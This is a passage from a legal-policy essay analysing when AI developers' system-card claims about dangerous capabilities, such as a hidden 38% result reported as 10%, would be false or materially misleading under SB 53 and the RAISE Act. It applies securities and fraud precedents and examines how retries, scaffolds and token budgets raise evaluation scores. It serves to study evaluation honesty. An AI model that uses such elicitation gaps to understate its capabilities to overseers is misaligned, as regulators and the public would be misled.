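The omitted facts have to be important enough to undermine the opinion. Kagan gave the example of a company whose six senior lawyers approve a practice while one junior lawyer has doubts. The company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the doubts, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right, because readers know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. An investor who sues must also identify the particular facts the company left out, rather than just allege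 that it had no reasonable grounds.

*Omnicare* interprets a federal securities law, so state courts need not follow it when applying SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They will probably borrow from it, because Kagan's opinion relies heavily on the older law of misrepresentation that state courts also use. Under that law, courts are especially willing to find an implied basis when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener cannot get. An AI developer has such knowledge about any tests it ran but chose not to publish.

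### Three common sentences

A developer that writes "We found no evidence of" a dangerous ability is mostly stating a fact, not an opinion, because it is saying that it looked and found nothing. If one of its tests did point to the ability, the sentence is false, even if the staff considered the evidence weak. A more common problem is a search that could not have found much. A developer that asked its model three questions about viruses could truthfully write that it found no evidence of expert knowledge, but a reader would assume that it had done a proper test. This is close to Kagan's example of a company that calls its conduct lawful without asking a lawyer. OpenAI's wording for GPT-5, that it lacked "definitive evidence" of a dangerous ability, is safer because it implies that some evidence may exist.

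A developer's claim that a model is "below our threshold" is factual if the threshold is a number, such as OpenAI's 30% on the protein test, because anyone with the results can check it. With a descriptive threshold, such as Anthropic's for replacing rare specialists, the claim is an opinion about what the scores mean. Developers often add a reason, which may be false even if the opinion is sincere. For example, "We believe the model is below our threshold because its best score was 10%" misstates a fact if the model once scored 38%. That sentence also concerns the developer's compliance with its own framework, so a large developer could violate both of California's bans by making it.

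"We judge the risk to be low" is the closest of these to a pure opinion. A catastrophe the next month would not prove that the statement was false or that the developer lied, because unlikely events sometimes happen. A regulator would need evidence that the developer's leaders privately thought the risk was high, or that they left out something a reader would expect to hear. One dissenting grader among several would usually be like the junior lawyer, but a reader would expect to hear about a warning from most of the developer's own biosecurity staff or a contrary finding from a government testing institute.

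The level of detail in a statement also affects how much investigation a reader expects behind it. In *Omnicare*, Kagan said that a reader would assume more investigation behind "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" than behind "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand". A developer that puts the chance of catastrophic misuse at 0.2% therefore implies that it calculated the figure, which it would not imply by calling the chance "low". The developer should say so if the figure is a guess.

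### Testing the worked example

The table tests the two claims in the worked example's system card and two sentences the developer might have written instead. It assumes that someone at the company knew about the 38% result before publication, and it does not cover materiality or the good-faith exception.

| Sentence | If the law forbids only false statements | If it also forbids misleading ones |
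|---|---|---|
| "The model solved 5 of 50 tasks with one attempt each" | Lawful | Probably lawful in a table of results, but a half-truth if the card uses it to show that the model is safe |
| "The model cannot meaningfully assist" | Hard to prove false | Unlawful, because the developer left out its own contrary result |
| "The model is below our 30% threshold" | False if the framework counts repeated attempts | Also unlawful if the framework doesn't specify the number of attempts |
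| "We found no evidence that the model reaches 30%" | False | Unlawful |

The second sentence has no "we believe", and "cannot" expresses certainty, so a regulator could treat it as a statement of fact, like the executive's claim about her TVs. But a court would probably treat the sentence as an opinion, because "meaningfully" requires a judgement about how much help is too much, whereas anyone can compare the resolution of two screens.

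The developer may sincerely hold this opinion, and the 10% figure that supports it is correct. But the opinion's basis is weak. A reader would expect the opinion to fit the developer's results, one of which is above its own threshold. That result is hard to dismiss as a minor doubt, because it comes from the same 50 tasks and because a person trying to misuse the model could also retry. Under section 11, the developer would not be helped by the writer never having seen the result, because the relevant information is what the company had. The writer's knowledge matters much more under laws that require intent or recklessness.

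If nobody had run the ten-attempt test, the regulator would have a harder case, because it would have to argue that a reader of "cannot" expects the developer to have tried more than once. That argument seems reasonable to a specialist, but a court would want evidence of what readers expect.

A general warning elsewhere in the card might not keep the sentence from being misleading. Suppose the developer had added that its scores are lower bounds and that more attempts could raise them. A court would read the opinion together with that warning, but the developer would be describing as a possibility something it knew had already happened. In securities cases, the federal appeals court that covers California has held that warnings of this kind can themselves mislead. The developer would have done better to report the 38% and explain why it still thought the model's help fell short. Readers could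 then have disagreed with the opinion, but they would have had little reason to call it misleading.

### No report can include everything

Developers can fairly object that every system card omits most of what they know. They may test many versions of a model with many prompts, and some runs fail because of software bugs. A card that listed every result would be too long to use. If each omitted result could support a lawsuit, developers could not publish any summary without legal risk.

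*Omnicare* largely answers this objection. Kagan wrote that the rule on omissions is not a general duty to disclose, and that readers interpret an opinion in light of the surrounding text and "the customs and practices of the relevant industry". A developer can therefore leave out a run that a bug ruined, or a hundred results that agree with the one it published, but it can't safely leave out a result that would make a reasonable reader doubt its conclusion.

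*Evaluation Cards* found inconsistent reporting in AI, so custom is a less helpful guide there than in older industries. A developer could argue that readers therefore have no right to expect any particular test, and a regulator could reply that the developer has no established practice to rely on. Relying on custom could also reward bad habits, because readers would have less reason to expect results from repeated attempts if every company stopped publishing them. Courts would do better to start with the developer's published framework, where one exists, because a developer that names 30% as its danger threshold, for example, has told readers which results it considers important.

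Justice Antonin Scalia raised a more basic objection in his separate opinion in *Omnicare*. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's view of how much investigation is enough, so an honest expert who did too little might be guilty of malpractice but not of misrepresentation. This argument has some force for AI evaluations, because specialists still disagree about how much testing is needed to claim that a model cannot do something. A developer that honestly thought one attempt was enough would not, on his view, have misled anyone. The majority replied that readers depend more on a company when it has special knowledge, and so have more reason to assume that its opinions have a sound basis. That seems right for system cards, which few readers can check. Scalia's approach would also make it hard to act against a developer that had the 38% result and sincerely, if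 unreasonably, thought it unimportant.

Another worry is that developers will say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, including in interviews and blog posts. Omnicare had made a similar argument about opinions in registration statements. Kagan was not persuaded, partly because sellers have strong commercial reasons to keep talking, and partly because they can protect themselves by disclosing the basis of an opinion or saying how tentative it is.

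The commercial half of that answer is weaker for AI, since a company can advertise a model's coding ability without ever mentioning biological weapons. Large developers still have to publish their risk assessments, so the ban can't make them stop publishing system cards. The ban is more likely to discourage voluntary statements, such as an executive's frank remarks in an interview, and disclosures by smaller developers that don't have to publish their assessments.

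## When a misstatement is material

The California and New York legislatures did not define "materially" in their bans, and how much the bans discourage candid speech depends largely on that word. The tests that courts might borrow from older law are all based on whether the truth would have mattered to the audience, but they differ on how much it has to matter and what counts as proof.

### Investors

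The leading test for investors comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five people on its ten-member board. TSC then asked its shareholders to approve a sale to National in exchange for National's securities. A shareholder sued because the document recommending the deal left out several things, including a letter from the investment bank that had judged the deal fair. The letter showed that the bank had valued National's warrants (rights to buy shares later) at about $3.50 each, although they were trading at $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%.

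The appeals court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The justices thought this was too loose, because managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". They required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. This standard doesn't require proof that the vote would have gone differently. The fact only has to be significant to the shareholder's decision or, as the Court also put it, significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

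The total mix of information can help a defendant. TSC's document didn't mention that two National executives chaired TSC's board and its executive committee. But it prominently disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees on TSC's board, so the Court refused to call the omission material without a trial. It also left the question about the premium for trial. TSC's share price had risen since the two companies set the terms, and measured against the earlier prices, the premium on the common shares was 14% even at the warrants' lower value.

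A footnote in the opinion is more relevant to AI. The Court said there that leaving the 34% stake and the five directors out of the document would have been material as a matter of law, whether or not National actually controlled TSC. People who are unsure whether control exists may not leave out the facts that suggest it. A developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous is in much the same position when it decides whether to publish the result that made it unsure.

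Some facts matter only because of what they might lead to. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger was public said the denials had kept the price down, according to NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*. The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company. A merger can transform a small company, so even early talks may be material. The Court pointed to evidence of probability such as board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations. It also held that a fact doesn't become material just because the company denied it, so a false denial of a trivial fact is immaterial.

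### Officials, paying customers and consumers

Laws against deceiving the government usually set a lower bar. *Kungys v. United States* (1988) concerned an immigrant from Lithuania who had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for a visa and later for citizenship. The Supreme Court asked whether the lie had a natural tendency to influence the official decision. It held that the government hadn't shown this, because no evidence established that the true date and place would have counted against him or led officials to other facts that did. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a prosecution under section 1001 for false statements on federal housing loan documents, the Court used the same test and held that a jury must apply it. A statement capable of influencing the decision can meet the test even if the official ignored it.

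The False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money, uses almost the same words, but the Supreme Court has read them more strictly. *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) began with the death of a teenager. Unlicensed staff at a Massachusetts mental health clinic had prescribed her medication, according to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Addresses Limits on Implied Certification Theory*. Her parents sued the clinic's operator for billing Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, without disclosing that it was breaking staffing and licensing rules. The Court held that a legal requirement is not automatically material, even if the government labels it a condition of payment. How the government acts is better evidence. If it regularly pays such claims in full while knowing about the violation, the violation probably isn't material.

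In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court came close to settling the materiality test for wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property. A painting contractor had won work on two Philadelphia landmarks by falsely promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business. The contractor argued that the state had lost nothing because the painting was done well. The Court upheld the convictions anyway and said that the "demanding" materiality requirement keeps fraud law from covering every lie told to get a deal.

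The Supreme Court didn't choose a test for materiality in *Kousisis*, because the contractor had never disputed that the lie was material. The contractor favoured the traditional rule, under which a misstatement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knew or should have known that this particular listener would. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Economic Loss Requirement for Wire Fraud but Underscores Materiality* (2025) points out that prosecutors proposed a narrower rule, that the lie must go to the essence of the bargain, even though they were defending convictions. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that this lie would count as material, since the contracts were for repairing bridges. The looser standard may survive in practice. Farella Braun + Martel's *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope* found trial judges still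 asking about a "natural tendency to influence" after the decision.

The choice of standard matters most when an AI developer sells to customers who don't care much about weapons. A firm that buys a model for bookkeeping might attach some importance to a false biology result, but the result is hardly the essence of its bargain. It might be the essence of the bargain for a government laboratory that insisted on a model below a danger threshold. *Kousisis* also confirms that wire fraud doesn't cover a lie aimed only at regulators' decisions, so if a developer hid the 38% purely to avoid regulation, and not to obtain money or property, prosecutors would have to charge it under another law.

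In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC defined a material claim as one likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. It presumes that express claims are material, and so are claims that significantly involve health or safety, though the company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence. The claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist" with biological weapons is an express claim about safety, so the FTC would presume it is material. The FTC's reasoning fits this claim less well than it would fit a safety claim about a car seat, because the danger is mostly to people other than the buyer, who might have bought the model anyway.

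### Evidence short of statistical significance

Evaluations are often small, and a developer might argue that an alarming result can't be material if chance could explain it. The drug company Matrixx tried this argument about Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement in 10b-5 Action*. The company had received reports of users losing their sense of smell and didn't disclose them. When investors sued, it said the reports were too few to be statistically significant.

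In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected statistical significance as a bright-line test for materiality. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors may too. Materiality depends on the "source, content, and context" of the reports, as quoted in Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* explains that companies still don't have to disclose every complaint and that statistical significance remains relevant. But Matrixx had issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared its cold remedy, Zicam, when it hadn't studied the problem.

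In the worked example, the model solved 19 of 50 tasks (38%) with ten attempts each, which is above the 30% threshold. A model whose true success rate was exactly 30% would solve 19 or more about 14% of the time, so the result is not significantly above the threshold by the usual 5% standard. If materiality required statistical significance, the developer could stay silent until the model solved 21 tasks, or 42%. On a ten-task test, it could stay silent until the model solved 6, or 60%. Developers could therefore hide higher success rates by running smaller tests.

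Under *Matrixx*, a developer in a securities case cannot defend a misstatement as immaterial merely because the result was not statistically significant, and courts have no obvious reason to be more lenient about catastrophic risk. The developer's own framework also supports this conclusion, since it requires safeguards at a score of 30% and does not mention statistical significance.

Small tests also produce false alarms, and the same approach lets developers leave many of them out. Suppose an automatic grader flags a transcript as dangerous, and two biologists find that it repeats a paragraph from a textbook. The developer can leave out this alarm because the grader is unreliable and the content is harmless. That would not be acceptable if the biologists had raised the alarm themselves.

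### Crossing the threshold

A useful shortcut for judging materiality is to check whether the correct evaluation result would change what the developer's framework requires. A correction from 10% to 38% would, because the developer then needs stronger safeguards. A reasonable regulator would give that change weight, and an investor might too. It could also influence an official decision, because California can penalise a large developer for not following its own framework.

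Correcting 10% to 12% means that the model solved one more task, which could easily be luck, and the framework requires the same safeguards at either rate. The correction could matter only indirectly. For example, if the sixth success came from a retry, mentioning the retry might have led an official to ask what happened with more retries. *Kungys* does not rule out that argument, but the government would have to show that the question would predictably have revealed the 38% figure.

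The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is material. Correcting a score from 28% to 30% also changes the result of only one task, yet it crosses the threshold. Any fixed threshold can make a single task this important. A developer might call that absurd, but it chose to have a threshold.

An error can also be material without crossing a threshold. If the card lists 10% and the true figure is 28%, the safeguards stay the same, but a reader would stop believing that the model is far from dangerous. If the card lists 32% and the true figure is 70%, a reader might doubt that the safeguards are strong enough. Crossing a threshold matters less when the developer has already adopted the safeguards it would trigger. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in biology although it passed only three of the four tests for that level, so a modest error in one of those scores would probably not have changed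 its safeguards.

The main weakness of the shortcut is that developers set their own thresholds, so relying on it alone would give the least cautious developers the most freedom to misreport their results. A developer that had set its threshold at 60% could hide the 38% and say that no decision depended on it. A court would then need another standard, such as other companies' thresholds for the same test or the opinions of independent specialists.

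### The reasonable reader of a system card

*TSC* could use a reasonable shareholder as its standard because the document at issue asked shareholders to vote. A system card doesn't call for any particular decision from its readers, and SB 53 doesn't specify whose decisions count. The statute's opening findings offer some guidance. The California Legislature wanted reporting that would "provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information", and it referred to alerting policymakers and the public to serious risks, so investors and customers are not the main audience.

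If the reader is an ordinary member of the public, a court should ask what that person would think of the omitted fact after someone explained it in plain words. The developer might argue that leaving out the number of attempts can't matter to a reader who wouldn't understand it, but people can care about a test's result without understanding the test. Most people couldn't interpret the 38% on their own, but they would understand that the model had reached the developer's danger level and that the developer had released it without the required protection.

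If materiality were judged from the point of view of a specialist in AI evaluation, the exact prompts, the software version and the grading rules might all become material, because specialists use such details to judge a test. This would push developers to disclose the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court warned about in *TSC*. The FTC judges a claim that targets a particular group from that group's point of view, but developers write system cards for several groups at once.

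Materiality should probably be judged by what would matter to a policymaker with competent technical advice. Policymakers are among the readers named in the findings, and they decide such things as whether to investigate a developer, propose a law or prepare hospitals for an attack. With technical advice, they can see why ten attempts differ from one without needing to know every prompt. Choosing this reader would also protect the public, who mostly depend on officials to act for them.

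The developer may know that a particular reader cares about something unusual. If a government testing institute has asked how many attempts a model had, the traditional rule discussed in *Kousisis* would make the answer material even if other readers would ignore it.

If an outside evaluator had published the 38% figure, the developer could argue that it was already part of the total mix of information available to a policymaker. That defence is stronger when the figure is easy to find. The disclosures that helped TSC were prominent and in the same document, whereas a policymaker might never see a separate report or might not realise that it covered the same tasks.

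### A small chance of catastrophe

A harder case is a warning that doesn't change any score. Suppose one of the developer's biosecurity specialists reads a transcript from a separate test and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the released model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. The framework has no rule about such estimates. The system card says testers "saw no warning signs" of catastrophic misuse.

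*Basic* weighs an event's probability together with its magnitude. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, which is hard to call unimportant. But *Basic* is a securities case, and it measures magnitude by the event's significance to the company. If the attack would destroy the company, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it reduces the expected value of the shares by about 0.1%, which many investors would consider unimportant. The same formula can therefore make the warning material to the public and immaterial to shareholders. A court that borrowed it for SB 53 should count the harm to the public, because the Act defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage.

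*Escobar* can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose several other developers had published similar warnings and California had done nothing about any of them. The developer could argue that such warnings don't matter to officials, just as a broken rule doesn't matter to a government that keeps paying the contractor who broke it.

Officials' actions so far are mixed evidence of whether they would act on a 1 in 1,000 estimate. After OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, California's Attorney General investigated, served a subpoena and then sued, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). This shows that officials act after an attack, but it doesn't show that they would act on such an estimate. In September, the Attorney General also joined a coalition urging Congress to regulate AI, and the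 announcement cited Anthropic's report that people had tried to use its models to develop weapons. This is closer evidence because a developer's disclosure, and not only an attack, helped prompt the action, though signing a letter is easier than opening a case.

*Basic* seems the better guide here. In *Escobar*, the government had to decide whether to pay. SB 53 doesn't give California the power to approve or block a model's release, so the state's inaction may show only that it had no good way to act. Inaction also means little unless officials knew the facts. In *Kousisis*, Thomas suggested that widespread cheating might show that the government didn't really care about a rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that nothing in the record showed that the state had paid in full while knowing that contractors had broken the rule. Her objection is even stronger for AI evaluations, where officials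 often can't learn about an unpublished result.

The table shows how each test applies to the three errors. The assumed reader is a consumer in the last row and a policymaker in all the others.

| Test | 10% should be 38% | 10% should be 12% | Omitted 1 in 1,000 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance in the total mix | Material | Not material | Probably material, unless the card already admits a similar risk |
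| Probability and magnitude | Material | Not material | Material if the court counts harm to the public |
| Natural tendency to influence a decision | Material | Not material | Probably material |
| How the government behaves when it knows | Probably material | Not material | Not material if officials have ignored similar warnings |
| FTC presumption | Presumed material | Presumed material, but easy to rebut | Presumed material |

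### Whether everything about catastrophe is material

One objection to weighing magnitude is that any stray result could be material, and the word "materially" would no longer exclude anything. If an attack could kill 100 million people, for example, even a 1 in 10 million chance of it means an expected 10 deaths.

Materiality depends on how much the truth changes the reader's estimate of the risk, not on how bad the catastrophe would be. Correcting 10% to 12% barely changes that estimate, while the specialist's warning might raise it a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The objection would be right if courts only multiplied the probability of a catastrophe by its severity, because developers would then have to worry about almost every error in a chapter on biological weapons.

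The probability also needs supporting evidence. A worried employee's guess is weaker evidence than an estimate based on a transcript that other specialists have checked. Courts could look for the equivalent of the board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers cited in *Basic*. If executives held an emergency meeting about the warning, or delayed the release to study it, they would struggle to argue that no reasonable reader would have cared.

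The wording of SB 53 gives another reason not to count every tiny chance of mass harm as material. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, and the word "material" would be redundant if any chance were material. The Legislature evidently thought some chances are too small to matter, but it didn't say how small, so a developer that estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000 can't be sure whether that risk is material.

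That uncertainty is a real drawback, but developers can reduce it through what they write. A card that calls the risk "low, but still not negligible", as Anthropic's did, leads readers to expect some worrying evidence, so one more faint sign may not change the total mix of information much. The same sign would surprise readers of a card that says "cannot", because they would expect no such evidence.

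## Leaving out how hard the testers tried

The 10% and the 38% in the worked example come from the same model and the same 50 tasks, and differ only because the testers let the model try again for the 38%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a result depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind and the way they sampled answers, as well as on the model. Testers can therefore change the result substantially without changing the model. A reader who sees only "10%" can't tell whether the model is weak or the testers didn't try hard enough.

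### What testers can do to raise a score

The UK government tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and keep the best one. They can also put the model in a scaffold, which is software that runs it step by step and feeds the results back to it, or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which the improvement from such techniques was equivalent to that from using 5 to 20 times more computation in training.

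Two other methods need more money or access. Testers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, either on similar tasks or to stop it refusing. They can also let it work for longer, which they usually measure in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

Outside evaluators can do only what the developer's access allows. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. In its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but did not verify this. If such an assurance were false, the evaluator would publish a low score in good faith, and the developer would have made the misleading statement. California's ban could cover even a private assurance like this if it concerned catastrophic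 risk.

### How far scores move

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent experiment, in which AISI tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. AISI raised the token limits well above the usual ones and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved. The table shows how much the larger token limits added, averaged over the models.

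| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

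The first two gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual limits are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a real exception, since every model levelled off within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens.

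Retries raised scores on all five benchmarks, adding between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam compared with the first submission alone. They even added 14.2 points on a pass-or-fail version of the HealthBench score. These results show that a model that gains nothing from working longer may still gain from trying again. None of the benchmarks measures help with biological weapons, so they can't show how large the gap would be for the tasks in the worked example.

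In cybersecurity the gaps are larger. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. This means they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide much of what this year's can do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

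A better scaffold can matter as much as a bigger budget. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. As Opus used more reasoning effort, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 0.711 to 0.856, though the model itself did not change.

But extra effort sometimes doesn't improve a score. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding tools, and found no significant difference for the two models it tested. When it gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, the preliminary result barely changed. More effort can even lower a score. According to a correction in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the company's Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max".

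So a regulator can't assume that more effort would have produced a much higher score. It needs evidence about the kind of task and the kind of effort at issue. For repeated attempts, simple arithmetic can provide some of that evidence.

### What ten attempts do to a score of 10%

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails k attempts in a row is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

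If p is 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. A model with that p on all 50 tasks would solve about 33 of them. But a model can also average 10% per attempt by having a 25% chance on 20 tasks and no chance on the other 30. With ten attempts at each task, it would solve 20 × (1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>), or about 19, which is the result in the worked example. A model that always solves the same 5 tasks and never any others also averages 10%, but retries would add nothing to its score.

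| Chance of success per attempt | Tasks solved, 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on all 50 tasks | 5 | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| 25% on 20 tasks, 0% on 30 | 5 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| 100% on 5 tasks, 0% on 45 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three models have the same average score on a single attempt, so that score can't tell a reader which row describes the model. The top row is the highest that independent attempts can reach from an average of 10%. Going from no chance to a small chance on a task helps a lot when there are ten tries, while going from a good chance to a certainty hardly helps, so an even spread gives the most solved tasks. From a true average of 10%, ten attempts can give anything between 10% and about 65%. (The true average is itself uncertain when it comes from only 50 attempts.)

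Testers can find out by repeating the tasks and recording which ones the model solves. Two attempts per task would usually distinguish the bottom row from the other two, but would barely separate those two from each other, since they would average 9.5 and 8.75 solved tasks. After ten attempts, they would be far apart.

Real models seem to fall between the extremes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of roughly half. If it had that same chance on every task, six attempts at each (METR's usual number) would solve about 98% of them at least once, but METR's description implies a figure closer to two-thirds.

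*CurveShift* (2026) found an even smaller effect. Older models solved 3.8% of a set of hard problems per attempt and only 7.0% within ten attempts. If every attempt at every problem had had the same independent chance of success, they would have solved about 32% within ten. A developer with a model like that could reasonably call the number of attempts a minor detail, but the developer in the worked example can't, because its score nearly quadrupled.

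### Whether anyone can tell which attempt worked

The developer has a better reply, which is that counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds assumes someone can recognise the success. The testers had an answer key, but a person trying to make a weapon would have ten different answers and might not know which one to trust.

In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, retries added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Even the second figure is too high, because it counts correct answers that the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

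In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The composite's 50% time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for the model itself. METR warned that the 10-hour figure was biased well upward because this method selects the luckiest agent on each task after the results are known.

How much this helps the developer depends on the task. A hacker learns quickly whether an exploit works, so retrying helps almost as much as it does in testing. Someone following a biological protocol might need weeks in a laboratory to find out, and each failure uses up materials and risks discovery. If the 50 biology tasks are like that, 38% may overstate what a real user would get from ten attempts. The developer could fairly say so in the system card, but that doesn't justify leaving out the 38%, especially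 as 10% would be right only if a user never compared two answers or asked the model to check one.

### When silence about effort misleads

Leaving out how hard the testers tried does little harm if the developer has checked that extra effort doesn't change the results. In a chapter on catastrophic risk, though, the omission is likely to mislead in three situations.

**A likely attacker would try much harder.** People read a test for dangerous capabilities to learn what someone could do with the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, therefore compares elicitation with the effort that "a motivated bad actor" would make. AISI also adjusts its testing to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different attackers.

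By this standard, one attempt without tools is a very poor test. At the $10 per run that AISI paid for its long cyber runs, ten attempts at a task would cost about $100. A developer could more easily defend leaving out a month of specialised fine-tuning on rented computers if it was worried about amateurs and the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) were secure. That omission would be hard to defend for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

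One attempt isn't a good measure of what the model can do, even if refusals, monitoring and bans keep real users from trying repeatedly. The developer can discuss those safeguards when it explains its conclusion about risk. OpenAI already assumes a persistent attacker when it tests safeguards. For one test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance by the number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A company that does this can't easily argue that the number of attempts is irrelevant to measuring ability.

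A developer's own rules may determine whether its statement about testing was false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to base its elicitation resources on those available to the actors in its threat models. If a large developer with such a rule tested its model only once per task and then said it had followed its framework, that claim could be false even if the score was accurate.

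**The developer has a higher result from more effort.** This is the clearest of the three cases, because the higher score would make a reader doubt the developer's conclusion. The developer should publish the highest credible result, or at least say that it exists and explain why they give it less weight. The Vending-Bench correction shows that the highest result doesn't always come from the highest effort, so "we report results at maximum effort" may not be enough.

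The question is harder when a higher result arrives after publication. The developer's sentence was honest when it was written. SB 53 forbids making a misleading statement, and leaving an old one online might not count as making one. Repeating the sentence in a new blog post would be a new statement. Corrections are practical, since OpenAI amended its Astra card on three dates in September 2026, once to revise scores on a medical test it had configured wrongly.

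**Some wording implies a best attempt.** "The model solved 5 of 50 tasks with one attempt each" reports only that result. "We were unable to get the model to reach our threshold" and "cannot" both imply that somebody made a serious effort. Phrases such as "extensive elicitation" or "state-of-the-art scaffolding" are explicit claims about what the testers did, so staff records can show them to be false even if nobody runs a stronger test. If a developer tried one prompt and wrote "extensive", the statement is false whatever the model's true ability.

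These situations can overlap, and the worked example has all three. If nobody had run the ten-attempt test, the first and third would remain, but to show how much the missing effort mattered, the regulator would have to run a stronger test itself or find someone who had.

### What a developer should say about effort

A developer can fix most of this in a sentence or two. The developer in the worked example could have written, "The model solved 5 of 50 tasks with one attempt and no tools, and 19 with ten attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt was correct." A reader can then see how much retries matter and how generous the counting is.

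For other tests, the useful facts are the number of attempts, the tools and scaffold, any fine-tuning, the handling of refusals, the token limit, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that covers most of them. Some evaluators already report such facts routinely. For example, AISI puts "2.5M token budget" in the caption of its chart of cyber time horizons.

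A chart of scores against effort is better still, because readers can draw their own conclusions from it. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Sol that plots a benchmark score against output tokens. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a commentator's newsletter post, observed that the older GPT-5.5's score began to level off shortly after 100,000 tokens, while Sol's seemed far from doing so. Outsiders could therefore see that OpenAI's final figure for Sol probably understated what the model could do, which they couldn't have seen from a single score.

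### Testers could always have tried harder

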